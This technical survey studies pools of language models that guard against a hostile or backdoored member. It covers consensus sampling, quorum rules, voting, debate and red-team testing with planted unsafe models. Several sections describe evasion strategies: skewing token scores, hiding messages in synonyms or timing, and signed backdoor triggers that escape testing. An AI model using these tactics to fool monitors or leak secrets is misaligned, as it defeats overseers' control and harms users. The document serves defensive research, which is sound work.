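In a separate experiment with five bad teachers and one good one, the student did worse than the combined teachers. Out of 320 answers, it gave 12 bad medical answers and ended 203 with a joke, compared with 5 and 251 for the combined teachers. Narang and colleagues caution that the two runs weren't fully matched, so the training step may not account for the whole difference.

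### A fairer comparison with whole outputs

Narang and colleagues also ran consensus sampling on complete outputs in the medical test, where it returned only one or two of 80 answers. It abstained every time in the prefix test, and they concluded from the two results that it avoids harm mainly by abstaining.

That conclusion holds for the prefixes, but in the medical test it depends on s. The test used s = 1, which let a single bad teacher block every good answer. When three of the four teachers were good, the right setting was s = 3. With that setting, consensus sampling returned 78 of 80 medical answers, one of them bad, and identified the right intent 87.2% of the time. A token-level quorum of three returned all 80, also with one bad answer, and identified the right intent 86.4% of the time.

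Combining complete outputs can therefore work well when the good models are similar enough. These good teachers were nearly copies of each other, so the result doesn't show that independently developed models would agree as often.

### What the quorum tests show

Narang and colleagues tested unanimity with four teachers that each had a different prefix. Three had learned to end their answers with a joke, and the fourth was trained on the same kind of data with the jokes removed. The minimum rule kept the joke in none of 128 answers. A quorum of three kept it in 104, and the student trained on the quorum's answers kept it in 115. None of these answers began with any teacher's prefix.

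Adding teachers doesn't necessarily make unanimity harder to reach. In another test, all eight teachers had learned the joke, and the minimum rule kept it in 117 of 128 answers. One teacher that lacks the wanted behaviour can weaken it more than several extra teachers that have it.

The medical test shows a contrasting effect of relaxing the unanimity requirement. Each entry below is the number of bad answers out of 80, before any student training.

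| Bad teachers out of four | Quorum of three | Minimum | Base-relative minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 36 | 13 | 3 |

The quorum's results were given in the discussion of subset size, where the assumption that two models are safe was false because three teachers were bad. The developer would have had no sign of this problem from the joke test, where the same quorum had performed well.

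Unanimity did worse than the quorum when only one teacher was bad. The counts are small, but they fit the "argon2" example, in which a hostile model gave good tokens low scores and so left more probability for bad ones. So the minimum rule is not always the safest choice, even though it gives every model a veto.

Narang and colleagues advise choosing a quorum larger than the number of sources likely to share any one fault, but no larger than the number that teach the wanted behaviour. With two bad teachers, Q = 3 meets this condition but still gave 13 bad answers. On their own, the two good teachers gave bad advice in only 4% to 6% of answers. The increase could come from renormalising or from the quorum drawing on different good teachers for different tokens, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

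### Agreement in different words

A quorum still compares exact tokens. If one model introduces its joke with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", neither label has the other's support. Semantic smoothing addresses this by letting tokens support each other when they begin phrases with similar meanings. At each position, the system does the following:

1. Have every model write several short continuations.
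2. Use a separate model to turn each continuation into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a continuation from model i resembles one from another model, add support in model i's distribution for the first token of the other model's continuation.
4. Renormalise each model's distribution, then apply the minimum or another rule.

If D_i(v) is the support added for token v, model i's new probability for v is proportional to p_i(v) + λ × D_i(v). Narang and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and four continuations per model, each up to six tokens long. The system discards the continuations after the comparison, so each answer token can require up to 24 extra tokens from every model.

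Without smoothing or prefixes, the minimum rule kept a final label in 5 of 128 answers. Adding smoothing alone raised this to 111. This was an easy case because the software reduced any continuation that began with a label to the label itself, so it compared "joke" with "humor" rather than two complete paraphrases. Narang and colleagues leave more varied wording to future work.

Smoothing also weakens the protection that exact comparison gives. With the paper's settings, the added support can reach 2 while a model's original probabilities add up to 1, so up to two thirds of a safe model's smoothed distribution could come from other models' suggestions. A hostile model could exploit this if the embedding puts a secure function close to an insecure one. It could also hide a message in its choice between synonyms, which smoothing treats as interchangeable.

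### Models with different vocabularies

When models from different developers divide text into different tokens, simply matching tokens that look alike can make the models write worse. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, give the example of the name "Sofia", which one model splits into "So" and "fia" and another writes as a single token. If the combined system picks "So", the second model has to continue from a fragment it would rarely see in that position, and it may produce nonsense that later tokens build on.

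In the researchers' test on mathematics problems, two models scored 72.4% and 74.8% separately. Averaging their probabilities at every token reduced the score to 59.6%. The researchers' method has one model draft several tokens and the other check them. It combines the models only where a token boundary in the draft is also a boundary for the other model, and only if the two don't already agree enough. It scored 77.6%.

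That method is designed for accuracy and would be a weak safety check. It accepts a drafted token without further combination if the token's average probability across the models is above one half. In a pool of two, if a hostile drafter gives an unsafe token probability 1 and the safe model gives it 0.01, the average is 0.505 and the method accepts the token.

Another approach translates tokens through ordinary text. Chawla and colleagues decode the safe model's 50 most likely tokens into text and encode them again in the other model's vocabulary. When the models come from different families, about 12% of these tokens don't become a single token, and the default method drops them. Dropping tokens matters more when several models must agree than when one is known to be safe, because the minimum rule gives a dropped token a score of zero, so a translation failure rules the token out.

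Chan and colleagues' conversion to bytes gives all the models the same units, but generating text then takes more steps. Fine-tuned copies of one base model share a vocabulary, but they also share the base model's faults. Consensus sampling on complete outputs largely avoids the need for a shared vocabulary, because each model can score the finished text using its own tokens.

Commercial services return only the most likely tokens, which is another obstacle. The service must also let the deployer insert text the model didn't write, because each model has to continue the combined answer. Narang and colleagues tried token-by-token combination with two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which returned the five most likely tokens at each step, and two of Kimi K2.6, which returned up to twenty. System prompts gave the versions different animal preferences.

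The minimum rule abstained on 30.5% of the animal questions with GPT-3.5 and 22% with Kimi, because the two models' lists often had no token in common. With two models, the base-relative rule takes the median of their probabilities and the base model's, so a token can pass if it appears on any two of the three lists. This rule abstained on 10% of the questions with GPT-3.5 and 0.5% with Kimi. It cut the excess mentions of the two animals from 64–75% to 2.3% with GPT-3.5, and from 34–41% to 1.5% with Kimi.

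### Disagreement about when to stop

The token that ends an output goes through the same rule as every other token, so models that agree on an answer can still disagree about whether it is finished. Suppose two models end a finished answer with probability 0.90 and start a new line with probability 0.06, while a third ends it with probability 0.02 and starts a new line with probability 0.90. Ignoring other tokens, the minimum rule starts a new line 75% of the time, because the lowest probabilities are 0.02 for ending and 0.06 for a new line. A quorum of two ends the answer 94% of the time.

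Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, met what may be the same problem when combining specialised models. Their rule starts with the base model's probability and multiplies it by each specialist's change:

score(v) = p_0(v) × (p_1(v) / p_0(v)) × ... × (p_k(v) / p_0(v)).

A model combining one mathematics specialist and one coding specialist solved 30.5% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 24.4% for the coding specialist alone. On a school mathematics test, it scored 41.2%, below the mathematics specialist's 50.2%. Performance dropped sharply with more than two specialists. The system often produced gibberish after what looked like a complete piece of code.

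Kumar and colleagues suggest that the specialists disagreed about when to stop, but they didn't test this explanation or give figures for the decline. Their rule is also quite different from a quorum, because if one specialist makes a token 100 times as likely and the others leave it unchanged, the score includes the full increase. The result is a reason to test stopping separately in any pool of three or more models, but it doesn't show how often a minimum or quorum rule would fail this way.

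Models can also stop too early. In the test where the minimum rule kept no jokes, the fourth teacher had learned to end its answer where the others began theirs, which probably blocked the joke. When all eight teachers had learned the joke, those that gave it little probability at a particular point mostly spread their probability over many tokens instead of ending the answer, so the joke could still have the largest shared score.

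Under the minimum rule, a hostile model can keep an answer from ending by giving the end token almost no probability. The deployer therefore needs a length limit and should treat an answer that reaches it as a failed attempt, since the combined models never produced the end token.

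## Combining answers when probabilities are not available

Consensus sampling and the token-level rules compare the probabilities that several models assign to the same text. A deployer who rents models from commercial services often can't get those probabilities and has only the answers.

### What model services return

Some services return only a sample, which is text without probabilities. Others also return the probability of each token the model generated, usually as a logarithm, along with a few likely alternatives. Consensus sampling needs more than this, because every model has to compute the probability of text that another model generated. A deployer can always get these probabilities from open-weight models by downloading them and running them on its own computers.

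OpenAI's services now give less access to probabilities. Its newer models are mostly reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, warns that these models may not support every setting. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

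Another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, contains a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, which isn't a reasoning model. But OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 23 October 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

Even that request returns probabilities only for text the model itself writes. To score another model's 200-token answer, the deployer would have to make 200 requests, each sending the answer so far and asking for the next token. If any token is not among the 20 most likely, its probability is missing, and the deployer can't calculate the probability of the whole answer. Those improbable tokens matter most because they show where the models disagree.

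Access to log probabilities can also depend on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. Someone replied that this interface didn't support them yet. The exchange concerns an old model and doesn't cover Google's own interface, so a deployer should send a test request to each model before building a system that depends on its probabilities.

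### Why hidden reasoning makes scoring hard

Full access to a reasoning model doesn't solve the problem. The model first writes a reasoning text r, which the user may never see, and then an answer y. The same answer can follow from many different reasoning texts, so its probability is

p(y) = the sum of p(r) × p(y, given r) over all possible reasoning texts r.

Suppose a model can produce only three reasoning texts for a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then gives answer y with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0, respectively. Then p(y) = 0.40 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.43. A real model has far too many possible reasoning texts for this sum to be computed.

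The deployer could draw some reasoning texts at random and average the probability of the answer y after each. This works for a yes-or-no answer but not for a long one. Suppose a model picks one of a million equally likely plans for a program, and each plan leads to a different program. If the deployer draws 1,000 plans to score a given program, the plan that leads to it will be missing 99.9% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. Two identical honest models would then reject nearly all of each other's programs, although their true overlap is 1.

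Scoring the reasoning and the answer together avoids summing over every possible line of reasoning, because p(r) × p(y | r) is easy to calculate. But the models would then have to assign probability to the same reasoning, word for word, and their distributions overlap less as the text gets longer.

The deployer could also show each model the writer's reasoning and ask how likely the answer is to follow it. This removes the guarantee, because a hostile model could use its reasoning to argue for an unsafe answer. The other models' scores would then no longer measure how likely they are to write that answer by themselves.

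One arrangement described earlier avoids this problem. Large models only supply hints, and copies of a small model write the answers without hidden reasoning, so the deployer needs only the small model's probabilities.

### Voting on short answers

When the deployer has only samples, the simplest method is to ask every model and take the majority answer. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time.

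Shared errors remove this gain. In the table, each model is still right 90% of the time, but all three make the same mistake on some questions and err independently on the rest.

| Questions on which all three make the same mistake | Majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 97.2% |
| 2% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 90.0% |

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best model even when the models' errors are independent. If one model is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time.

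A hostile model does more damage. Suppose two honest models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, and a third model always votes for the wrong answer. The majority is right only when both honest models are right, which happens 81% of the time, so the deployer would do better using either honest model alone.

Voting can still provide a guarantee if the system abstains whenever too few models agree. Suppose the system returns an answer only if at least v models gave exactly that answer, and fewer than v models are unsafe. At least one safe model must then have given any answer that the system returns, so

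risk ≤ the sum of the safe models' risks.

If two of three models are safe, each with a risk of one in a million, requiring two matching answers limits the system's risk to two in a million. Requiring all the models to agree limits it to the risk of the safest model. The system then needs only one safe model, but any model can make it abstain by disagreeing.

This guarantee needs no probabilities, but it is useful only if the models often give exactly the same answer. Suppose two identical safe models each choose uniformly at random from a million good versions of a program. Their overlap is 1, so consensus sampling would always accept the first draw. But their samples would match only once in a million attempts on average, so a vote would almost always abstain.

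If the deployer instead makes the system return an answer even when no two answers match, the system has to choose one. Choosing at random is the same as picking a model at random, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Grouping equivalent answers makes matches more common. For example, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" can count as two votes for one answer. Simple rules can group numbers and multiple-choice letters, but other answers usually require a language model to judge whether they are equivalent.

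*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) contains instructions for such a judge. The judge should treat abbreviations, spelling variants and equivalent phrasing as the same answer. It should treat answers as different if they name different things, give different dates or numbers, or overlap only partly. If the judge finds no agreement, a second model picks the most likely answer, so the result then depends on that one model.

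Grouping answers weakens the guarantee because the system may return text that no safe model wrote. For example, the judge might group three password functions as equivalent even though one of them also lets an intruder in. If the system returns that one, the two safe models' answers have counted as votes for it. Hidden messages can also get through, as they can with semantic smoothing.

A deployer can avoid this by having ordinary software write the final answer from the result of the vote. If the models agree on the capital of Australia, the software can print "Canberra" from its own list of cities. The method works for facts, categories and yes-or-no decisions, but not for code or essays.

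### A vote on Colombian law

Several recent experiments compare votes with single models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The next three models also beat the vote.

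If the 15 models had erred independently at their measured rates, a majority would have been right on about 98% of questions. Instead, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these failures had causes that voting couldn't fix. A few questions referred to a document that the models didn't have, and one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. Another had an option that mistakenly read "thirty percent (10%)".

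In the study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%. A deployer who had to pick a model blindly would therefore have been better off with the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for a deployer who already knows which model is best.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and infer from this that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

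The vote covered only the multiple-choice part of the benchmark. Another 737 questions required written answers, which can't be counted the same way because their wording differs. No model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness on those questions.

### Unanimous mistakes in radiology

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, but some do much more harm than others. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured harm separately in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. For 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, a radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

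The researchers tested four fixed groups of three models. Each group decided by majority vote and answered the questions under three conditions: with no reference material, with retrieved articles, and with a clinician's explanation to which the researchers had added one distracting sentence.

The groups did better than the average of all 34 models in the study, but on average they were less accurate than their own best member and made more high-risk errors. As in the Colombian study, this comparison favours the single model, because the researchers used the same results to identify the best member. With only 200 questions, the highest of the three members' scores is also partly due to luck.

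Wind and colleagues also counted synchronized failures, in which all three models chose the same wrong option. These occurred on 5.9% of questions when the models had no reference material and on 6.5% when they were given retrieved articles. The highest rate was 9.0%, for a group of three large models (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1) given the articles. That group was wrong on 13% of questions, so about two thirds of its errors were unanimous, and abstaining whenever the models disagreed would have caught only the remaining third.

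In a synchronized failure, each of the three models would have made the same mistake alone, although the paper describes the problem as one that ensembles introduce. Voting adds false reassurance, because a doctor who sees three models agree has less reason to check the answer.

The study also shows why evidence about quality can't replace evidence about safety. A multi-step retrieval method raised average accuracy to 78.1%, from 76.0% with ordinary retrieval, but the rate of confident errors on the harmful options also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%.

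The same caution applies to any product that puts one question to several companies' models. Such a product is easy to build because intermediaries offer many companies' models through one interface. Manrique and colleagues, for example, reached all 15 of their models through OpenRouter. If the product's maker shows that the combined answers are more accurate or that users prefer them, that supports a claim about quality. Showing that the product is safe would require tests in which some of the models try to cause harm, which neither the law study nor the radiology study included.

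### Asking one model repeatedly

A cheaper way to vote is to ask one model the same question many times. Wind and colleagues tried this with eight models, usually taking 20 samples per question. Without reference material, accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 80.0%, and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%.

Taking more samples can make the result worse when the model's most common answer is wrong, because the majority vote then picks that answer more consistently. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The majority vote is right 35% of the time with three samples, 25% with 11, and 2% with 101.

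Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes having a person check whether the most common answers are right. The system asks each question perhaps ten times and groups the equivalent answers. A person then checks the most common answer for 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is

(number of questions with a correct top answer) / (number checked + 1).

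If 95 of 100 top answers are correct, the level is 95/101, or 94.1%. On average, the top answer will be right at least this often, provided future questions resemble the ones checked. The method treats the system as a black box, so a deployer could apply it to the vote of a whole pool.

Like other tests of ordinary size, it can't support claims about very rare harms, because even a perfect score on 100 questions gives a level of only 99.0%.

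### Trained combiners and routers

A deployer can train a separate program to judge which answer to trust, instead of giving every model one vote. Kallem (2026) did this in *Learning to Trust the Crowd* for three small open-weight models, using 1,000 questions from each of four tests of mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Kallem trained the program on 800 questions per test and used it to answer the other 200.

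For each answer, the program received measures of its similarity to the other answers, the quality of its reasoning, the model's stated confidence and the model's past accuracy on similar questions. The best version linked similar answers in a network and learned how much weight to give each link.

| Method | Average accuracy on the four tests |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice of model | 45.0% |
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
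| Best single model for each test | 55.6% |
| Trained combiner | 60.3% |

The similarity measures mattered most. When Kallem removed them from a simpler version of the program, its accuracy fell from 59.1% to 54.0%, below the best single model's. On questions about common misconceptions where "I don't know" was an option, the best version chose a plausible falsehood 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the majority vote.

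The paper's explanations deserve some caution. In one example, most models repeat a myth about vaccines while two answer carefully. That requires at least five models, but the study had only three.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) trains a language model to compare lines of reasoning instead of counting them. The training examples show the point where a correct and an incorrect line diverge. The correct line has more supporters in some examples and fewer in others, so the model can't learn to simply follow the majority.

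Both methods need questions with known answers. A combiner also has to be retrained when a supplier updates a model, and what it learned may not hold for new kinds of request. This is a serious weakness if a model has a backdoor, because the model could perform well in training, as it would in ordinary tests, and be given a high weight.

Routing sends each request to only one model, so the deployer pays for one answer instead of several. The router predicts from the question which model will answer it best. Kallem built such a router as a comparison but reported no score for it.

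Routing helps only if different models are good at different things. In the Colombian study, the models ranked in largely the same order in every area of law, so a router that chose by subject would have sent most questions to the same model. Routing also removes the protection of a pool, because no other model checks the answer. If a hostile model is the best at writing password functions, a good router will send it every request for one.

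### Models that discuss

The models could also see one another's answers and try to reach agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether models can do this when nothing is at stake. Each model started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposed a number and explained its choice to the others. The test ended when two thirds of the models voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The models succeeded if they all ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

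With no hostile models present, groups of models succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% compared with 33.3%). Mentioning that some participants might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added one to four hostile models to eight honest ones. Success became even rarer, mostly because the game ran out of time. The honest models seldom settled on an invalid number. If a system abstains when time runs out, running out of time is safer than agreeing on an invalid number.

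The models were small, came from one family, and faced only one hostile strategy. Ordinary software could easily do the task by having all the honest participants adopt the lowest starting number. The result is a good reason to let a program count the votes instead of asking the models to manage the process.

One possible advantage of discussion over voting is that a minority can explain why the majority is wrong. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu et al., 2026) proves that no rule based only on the final answers can make up for the lack of such an explanation. Suppose three of five models answer X and two answer Y. A rule that resists a corrupted minority has to choose X more often than not, because the two could be corrupted. If the three are corrupted instead, the votes are the same, so the rule still favors X. It could abstain to avoid giving the wrong answer, but it couldn't identify Y as the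 right one.

In one alternative, the models write an answer together. Each model in turn adds at most 100 tokens to a shared text, so an honest model can point out an error before the answer is finished. The group produces five such texts and takes a majority vote on their final answers.

Liu and colleagues tested groups of five copies of the same model on mathematics and logic questions. They corrupted some of the copies by adding a sentence to the prompt claiming that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct. When three or four copies were corrupted, writing together was on average 25.1 percentage points more accurate than independent voting. With three corrupted copies of Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on an object-tracking test rose from 0.8% to 89.1%.

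With one or two corrupted copies, the average difference was 0.1 points, though some cases were much worse. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 81.2% to 64.1% when two copies were corrupted.

The more familiar form of discussion, in which models read one another's complete answers and revise their own, helped less. It was 4.0 points more accurate than voting when most copies were corrupted, but 5.2 points less accurate when a minority were.

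However, the corrupted copies were weak opponents. Across 32 questions, an honest contribution raised the log odds of the right answer against the planted one by 0.352 on average, while a corrupted contribution lowered them by only 0.047. The corrupted copies had only received bad advice, and they often followed sound reasoning when they saw it. In one test, Llama-4-Scout was still right 78.1% of the time when all five copies had received the bad advice.

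A hostile model would argue for the wrong answer and could mislead honest models. It would also write part of the result itself. In the password example, it could use its 100 tokens to add a hidden way in, which later models couldn't remove because they can only add to the text.

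## Testing the combined system and limiting its use

A test with only well-behaved models shows how often the system abstains, but almost nothing about how it handles a hostile model. The deployer therefore has to add a deliberately unsafe model to the pool. This model should be harder to overcome than the corrupted copies in the group-writing experiment, which often gave up their wrong answer when shown sound reasoning.

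### Planting an unsafe model

The tester must be able to recognise the planted harm with certainty. A hidden message works if the tester holds the key, and so does a vulnerability from a known list. The planted model can then attack in three ways, from obvious to adapted:

1. It always writes the same unsafe output.
2. It behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then writes one of many unsafe outputs.
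3. It knows the rule and the other models' probabilities. It puts its own probability on the unsafe outputs that those models occasionally write, and gives good answers a score of zero.

A hypothetical example shows why the last attack matters. Two identical safe models write a vulnerable function 1% of the time, each time picking one of the same 100 texts with equal probability. Suppose s = 2 and R = 4. If a planted model always writes a vulnerable function outside those 100, the system never returns that function, but it returns one of the safe models' mistakes on 0.9% of requests. If the planted model always writes the same one of the 100 texts, the rate is still about 0.9%. If it spreads its probability evenly over all 100, the rate roughly doubles to 1.9%. The bound is 4% in all three cases.

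Published tests rarely go this far. The hostile source in the image experiment put all its probability on one prepared image, and Narang and colleagues state that sources which adapt to a known consensus rule remain untested. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes a protocol for a related problem, secret collusion among AI agents. The protocol first calibrates the detector on agents that don't collude. The colluders and the detector then adapt to each other over several rounds, and only encodings kept out of that process count towards the score. A deployer could likewise measure normal abstention with a trusted pool, let the attacker revise the planted model after each result, and save some prompts for the final test.

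The tester should evaluate each attack at several values of s and R. This needs no extra model calls if the software draws all R candidates every time, even after accepting one, and records every model's score. The tester can then recalculate the result for any s and any smaller R.

The results should be compared with two baselines. One is picking a model at random, which for complete outputs is the same as sampling from the averaged mixture. For token-level rules the two methods differ, because averaging at every token lets several models write parts of the same answer. The other baseline is the best single model, which the tester should choose using the company's ordinary quality tests on separate prompts. The planted model has to be a candidate too, since a real hostile model might score best.

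Sometimes the measured risk will exceed R times the safe models' average risk by more than chance can explain. The theorem rules this out, so the likely cause is a programming error or a model that doesn't sample according to its stated probabilities.

### Four rates

The tester should report useful answers, unsafe answers per request, unsafe answers per answer given, and abstentions. Here are invented counts for 1,000 requests.

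| System | Useful answers | Unsafe answers | Unsafe per request | Unsafe per answer given | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict pool | 340 | 12 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 600 |
| Permissive pool | 800 | 19 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 50 |
| Best single model | 900 | 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |

The strict pool has the lowest risk per request but the highest per answer. The same reversal occurred in the simulation in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. The relevant figure depends on what people do when they get no answer. If they give up, the strict pool's risk is 1.2%. If they resubmit the request until they get an answer, it is 3.0%. If they turn to the best single model, and it is no riskier on those requests than on others, the total is 1.2% + 0.6 × 2.5% = 2.7%, slightly above the 2.5% risk of using that model from the start. For the permissive pool, the same calculation gives 2.0%.

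Narang and colleagues calculated rates as a share of all requests in the prefix and medical tests, but as a share of completed answers in the animal test. They reported abstentions separately, so readers can convert between the two rates.

The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as useful. A polite refusal of a harmless request should not count, even though it isn't an abstention.

### What a small test can show

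If a system fails with probability p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test therefore rules out only those values of p that would have made it very unlikely. Kalai and colleagues found no hidden messages in 30 prompts and give a 95% interval of 0 to 12% for the true rate. At 12%, a clean run of 30 would happen about 2.5% of the time. (This interval is two-sided. A one-sided 95% limit, which allows 5%, is 9.5%.)

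If the combined system completes n trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails.

Abstentions weaken the evidence further. With one round, the system in the image experiment answered only 19 of the 30 prompts. When only those answers are counted, the same two-sided calculation gives an upper limit of 18% on the rate, instead of 12%.

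A tester also learns less from repeated answers to one prompt than from answers to different prompts. The 80 answers in Narang and colleagues' medical test came from only 16 prompts, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. Had all 80 answers been good, the one-sided upper limit on the rate of bad answers would be 3.7% if the answers were independent, but 17% if the five answers to each prompt always succeeded or failed together.

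The recorded scores can give a more precise estimate without more trials. In the example with 100 vulnerable texts, about a third of all draws are vulnerable because of the adapted model, and the system accepts each of these with probability 2.9%. In 300 rounds it would accept about three vulnerable texts, which estimates the 1% risk per round with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Averaging the acceptance probabilities of the vulnerable draws, counting every other draw as zero, estimates the same risk with a standard error of 0.08 points. This doesn't help with unsafe outputs that no model wrote during the test.

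Counting failures misses any that the tester can't recognise. The tester has the key to the planted message, but a hostile supplier would use a key of its own. Pretending to be the supplier's accomplice may not work either. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that once agents can authenticate their messages, an overseer can no longer pose as one of their partners. Similarly, a model with a backdoor could respond only to a trigger carrying a valid digital signature. A clean test is therefore evidence that the rule resists the attacks the tester tried, but not that s of the real models are safe.

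### Risk over many requests

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. If ε is the average risk of the safest s models, the probability of at least one unsafe output in T requests is at most

T × R × ε.

This holds even if the failures are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But it requires ε to hold for every prompt, including prompts that contain earlier answers.

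The password-reset company accepted a risk of at most 10 in a million per request. Over 1,000 requests, the bound on the chance of any failure is 1%. Over 100,000 requests, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits that chance, though the expected number of vulnerable functions is still at most one. If the company wants at most a 1% chance of any backdoor in 10,000 functions, it can accept a risk of one in a million per request, which allows one round instead of ten.

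### How much an answer can leak

A hostile model may try to pass on a secret by influencing the answers. Kalai and colleagues bound how much it can pass on by using the hypothetical procedure described earlier, which matches consensus sampling exactly but takes all R drafts from safe models. The hostile models can affect only one whole number, which is from 1 to R for the draft returned, or R + 1 for abstention. Writing down that number takes log₂(R + 1) bits.

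The limit is easier to understand as the chance of guessing the secret correctly. Suppose the secret is one of N equally likely numbers, and the safe models' drafts don't depend on it. An accomplice who sees the result has at most R + 1 possible guesses, one for each draft and one for abstention, so the chance that any of them is right is at most (R + 1) / N.

With R = 22, each request has 23 possible results, so a result can carry about 4.5 bits. The made-up card numbers in the image experiment had 20 digits, which take 67 bits to store. One result barely improves an accomplice's chance of guessing such a number, but 15 results can combine in 23¹⁵ ways, which is more than the 10²⁰ possible card numbers. In the worst case, the whole number could leak over 15 requests. Abstentions count towards the 15 because they carry information too.

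Reaching that limit would be difficult. With two identical safe models, one hostile model, s = 2 and a single round, the hostile model can vary the abstention rate only between 0 and 50%. Whether the system answers can therefore carry about a third of a bit, compared with the theoretical limit of one bit for the whole result. But a deployer who doesn't know what the adversary can do should plan on the full limit.

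The cap on requests has to apply to each secret, across everyone who receives answers from models that have seen it, because 15 accomplices could get around a per-user cap by making one request each. Without a per-secret cap, the piece-by-piece extraction that Cohen describes can succeed however few bits each prompt may leak. Some models that stay within the leakage limit let a user recover all their training data with more than 99% probability. The user needs more prompts as the limit gets smaller, but the number grows only polynomially. Cohen's theorem concerns near access-freeness, but consensus sampling likewise limits leakage per answer.

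A few leaked bits can still do great harm. Schroeder de Witt starts from a problem that Lampson described in 1973, in which a program handles a customer's confidential data and encodes some of it in the amount of a bill. A program that leaks at random is unlikely to reveal the most damaging fact, but a strategic one can use a single bit to reveal whether the customer has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. A limit on bits therefore limits harm only if it is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact, if the sender isn't strategic, or if the sender and receiver have no shared understanding of which fact to send. Even with R = 1, consensus sampling's proven limit is one bit, so it protects a card number much better than a yes-or-no secret.

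The proof also covers only what the accomplice can learn from the result. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, lists other channels, such as the time between actions and the length of an output. The limit already covers length, which is part of the output, but it doesn't cover timing, so a hostile model can send a signal by delaying its scores. *AgenticOS* handles this by releasing requests in fixed time windows, and a deployer could do the same with answers. If a model runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can read the prompt without any hidden channel, so the safest course is to keep the secret out of the prompt.

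### Agents that take many steps

Kalai and colleagues leave open the question of extending consensus sampling to agents, which are systems that act repeatedly, for example by reading files, running code and sending messages. No later paper appears to have proved such an extension.

Adding up the risk bounds for each step gives a bound for the whole task if every harmful run contains a step that is unsafe given what came before it. With 50 steps and a bound of 10 in a million per step, the bound for the task is 500 in a million. But the safe models must remain safe in situations that a hostile model has helped to create.

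Some harms come from a combination of actions that would each be harmless alone. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a working file at step 3 and publish the whole folder at step 9. A weaker bound still holds for the whole run if the system stops whenever it abstains. Each action is at most R times as likely as under a safe model picked at random, so a run of T actions is at most R^T times as likely as it would be for an agent that picks a new safe model at random at every step. With R = 3 and ten steps, that factor is 59,049.

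With R = 1, the factor stays at 1, but few runs may finish. If the acceptance mass is 0.9 at every step, the system completes only 35% of ten-step tasks. The comparison is also less reassuring because switching between safe models can be unsafe. For example, one model may copy the records and another may publish the folder, although neither would do both.

Related work solves different problems. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) bounds the probability of dangerous events over a long run for a system that learns to imitate a demonstrator. The system deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator for help. This resembles abstention, but it relies on a known, safe demonstrator rather than a safe subset of models whose members are unknown. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) combines agents by majority vote but treats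 their errors as accidental rather than adversarial.

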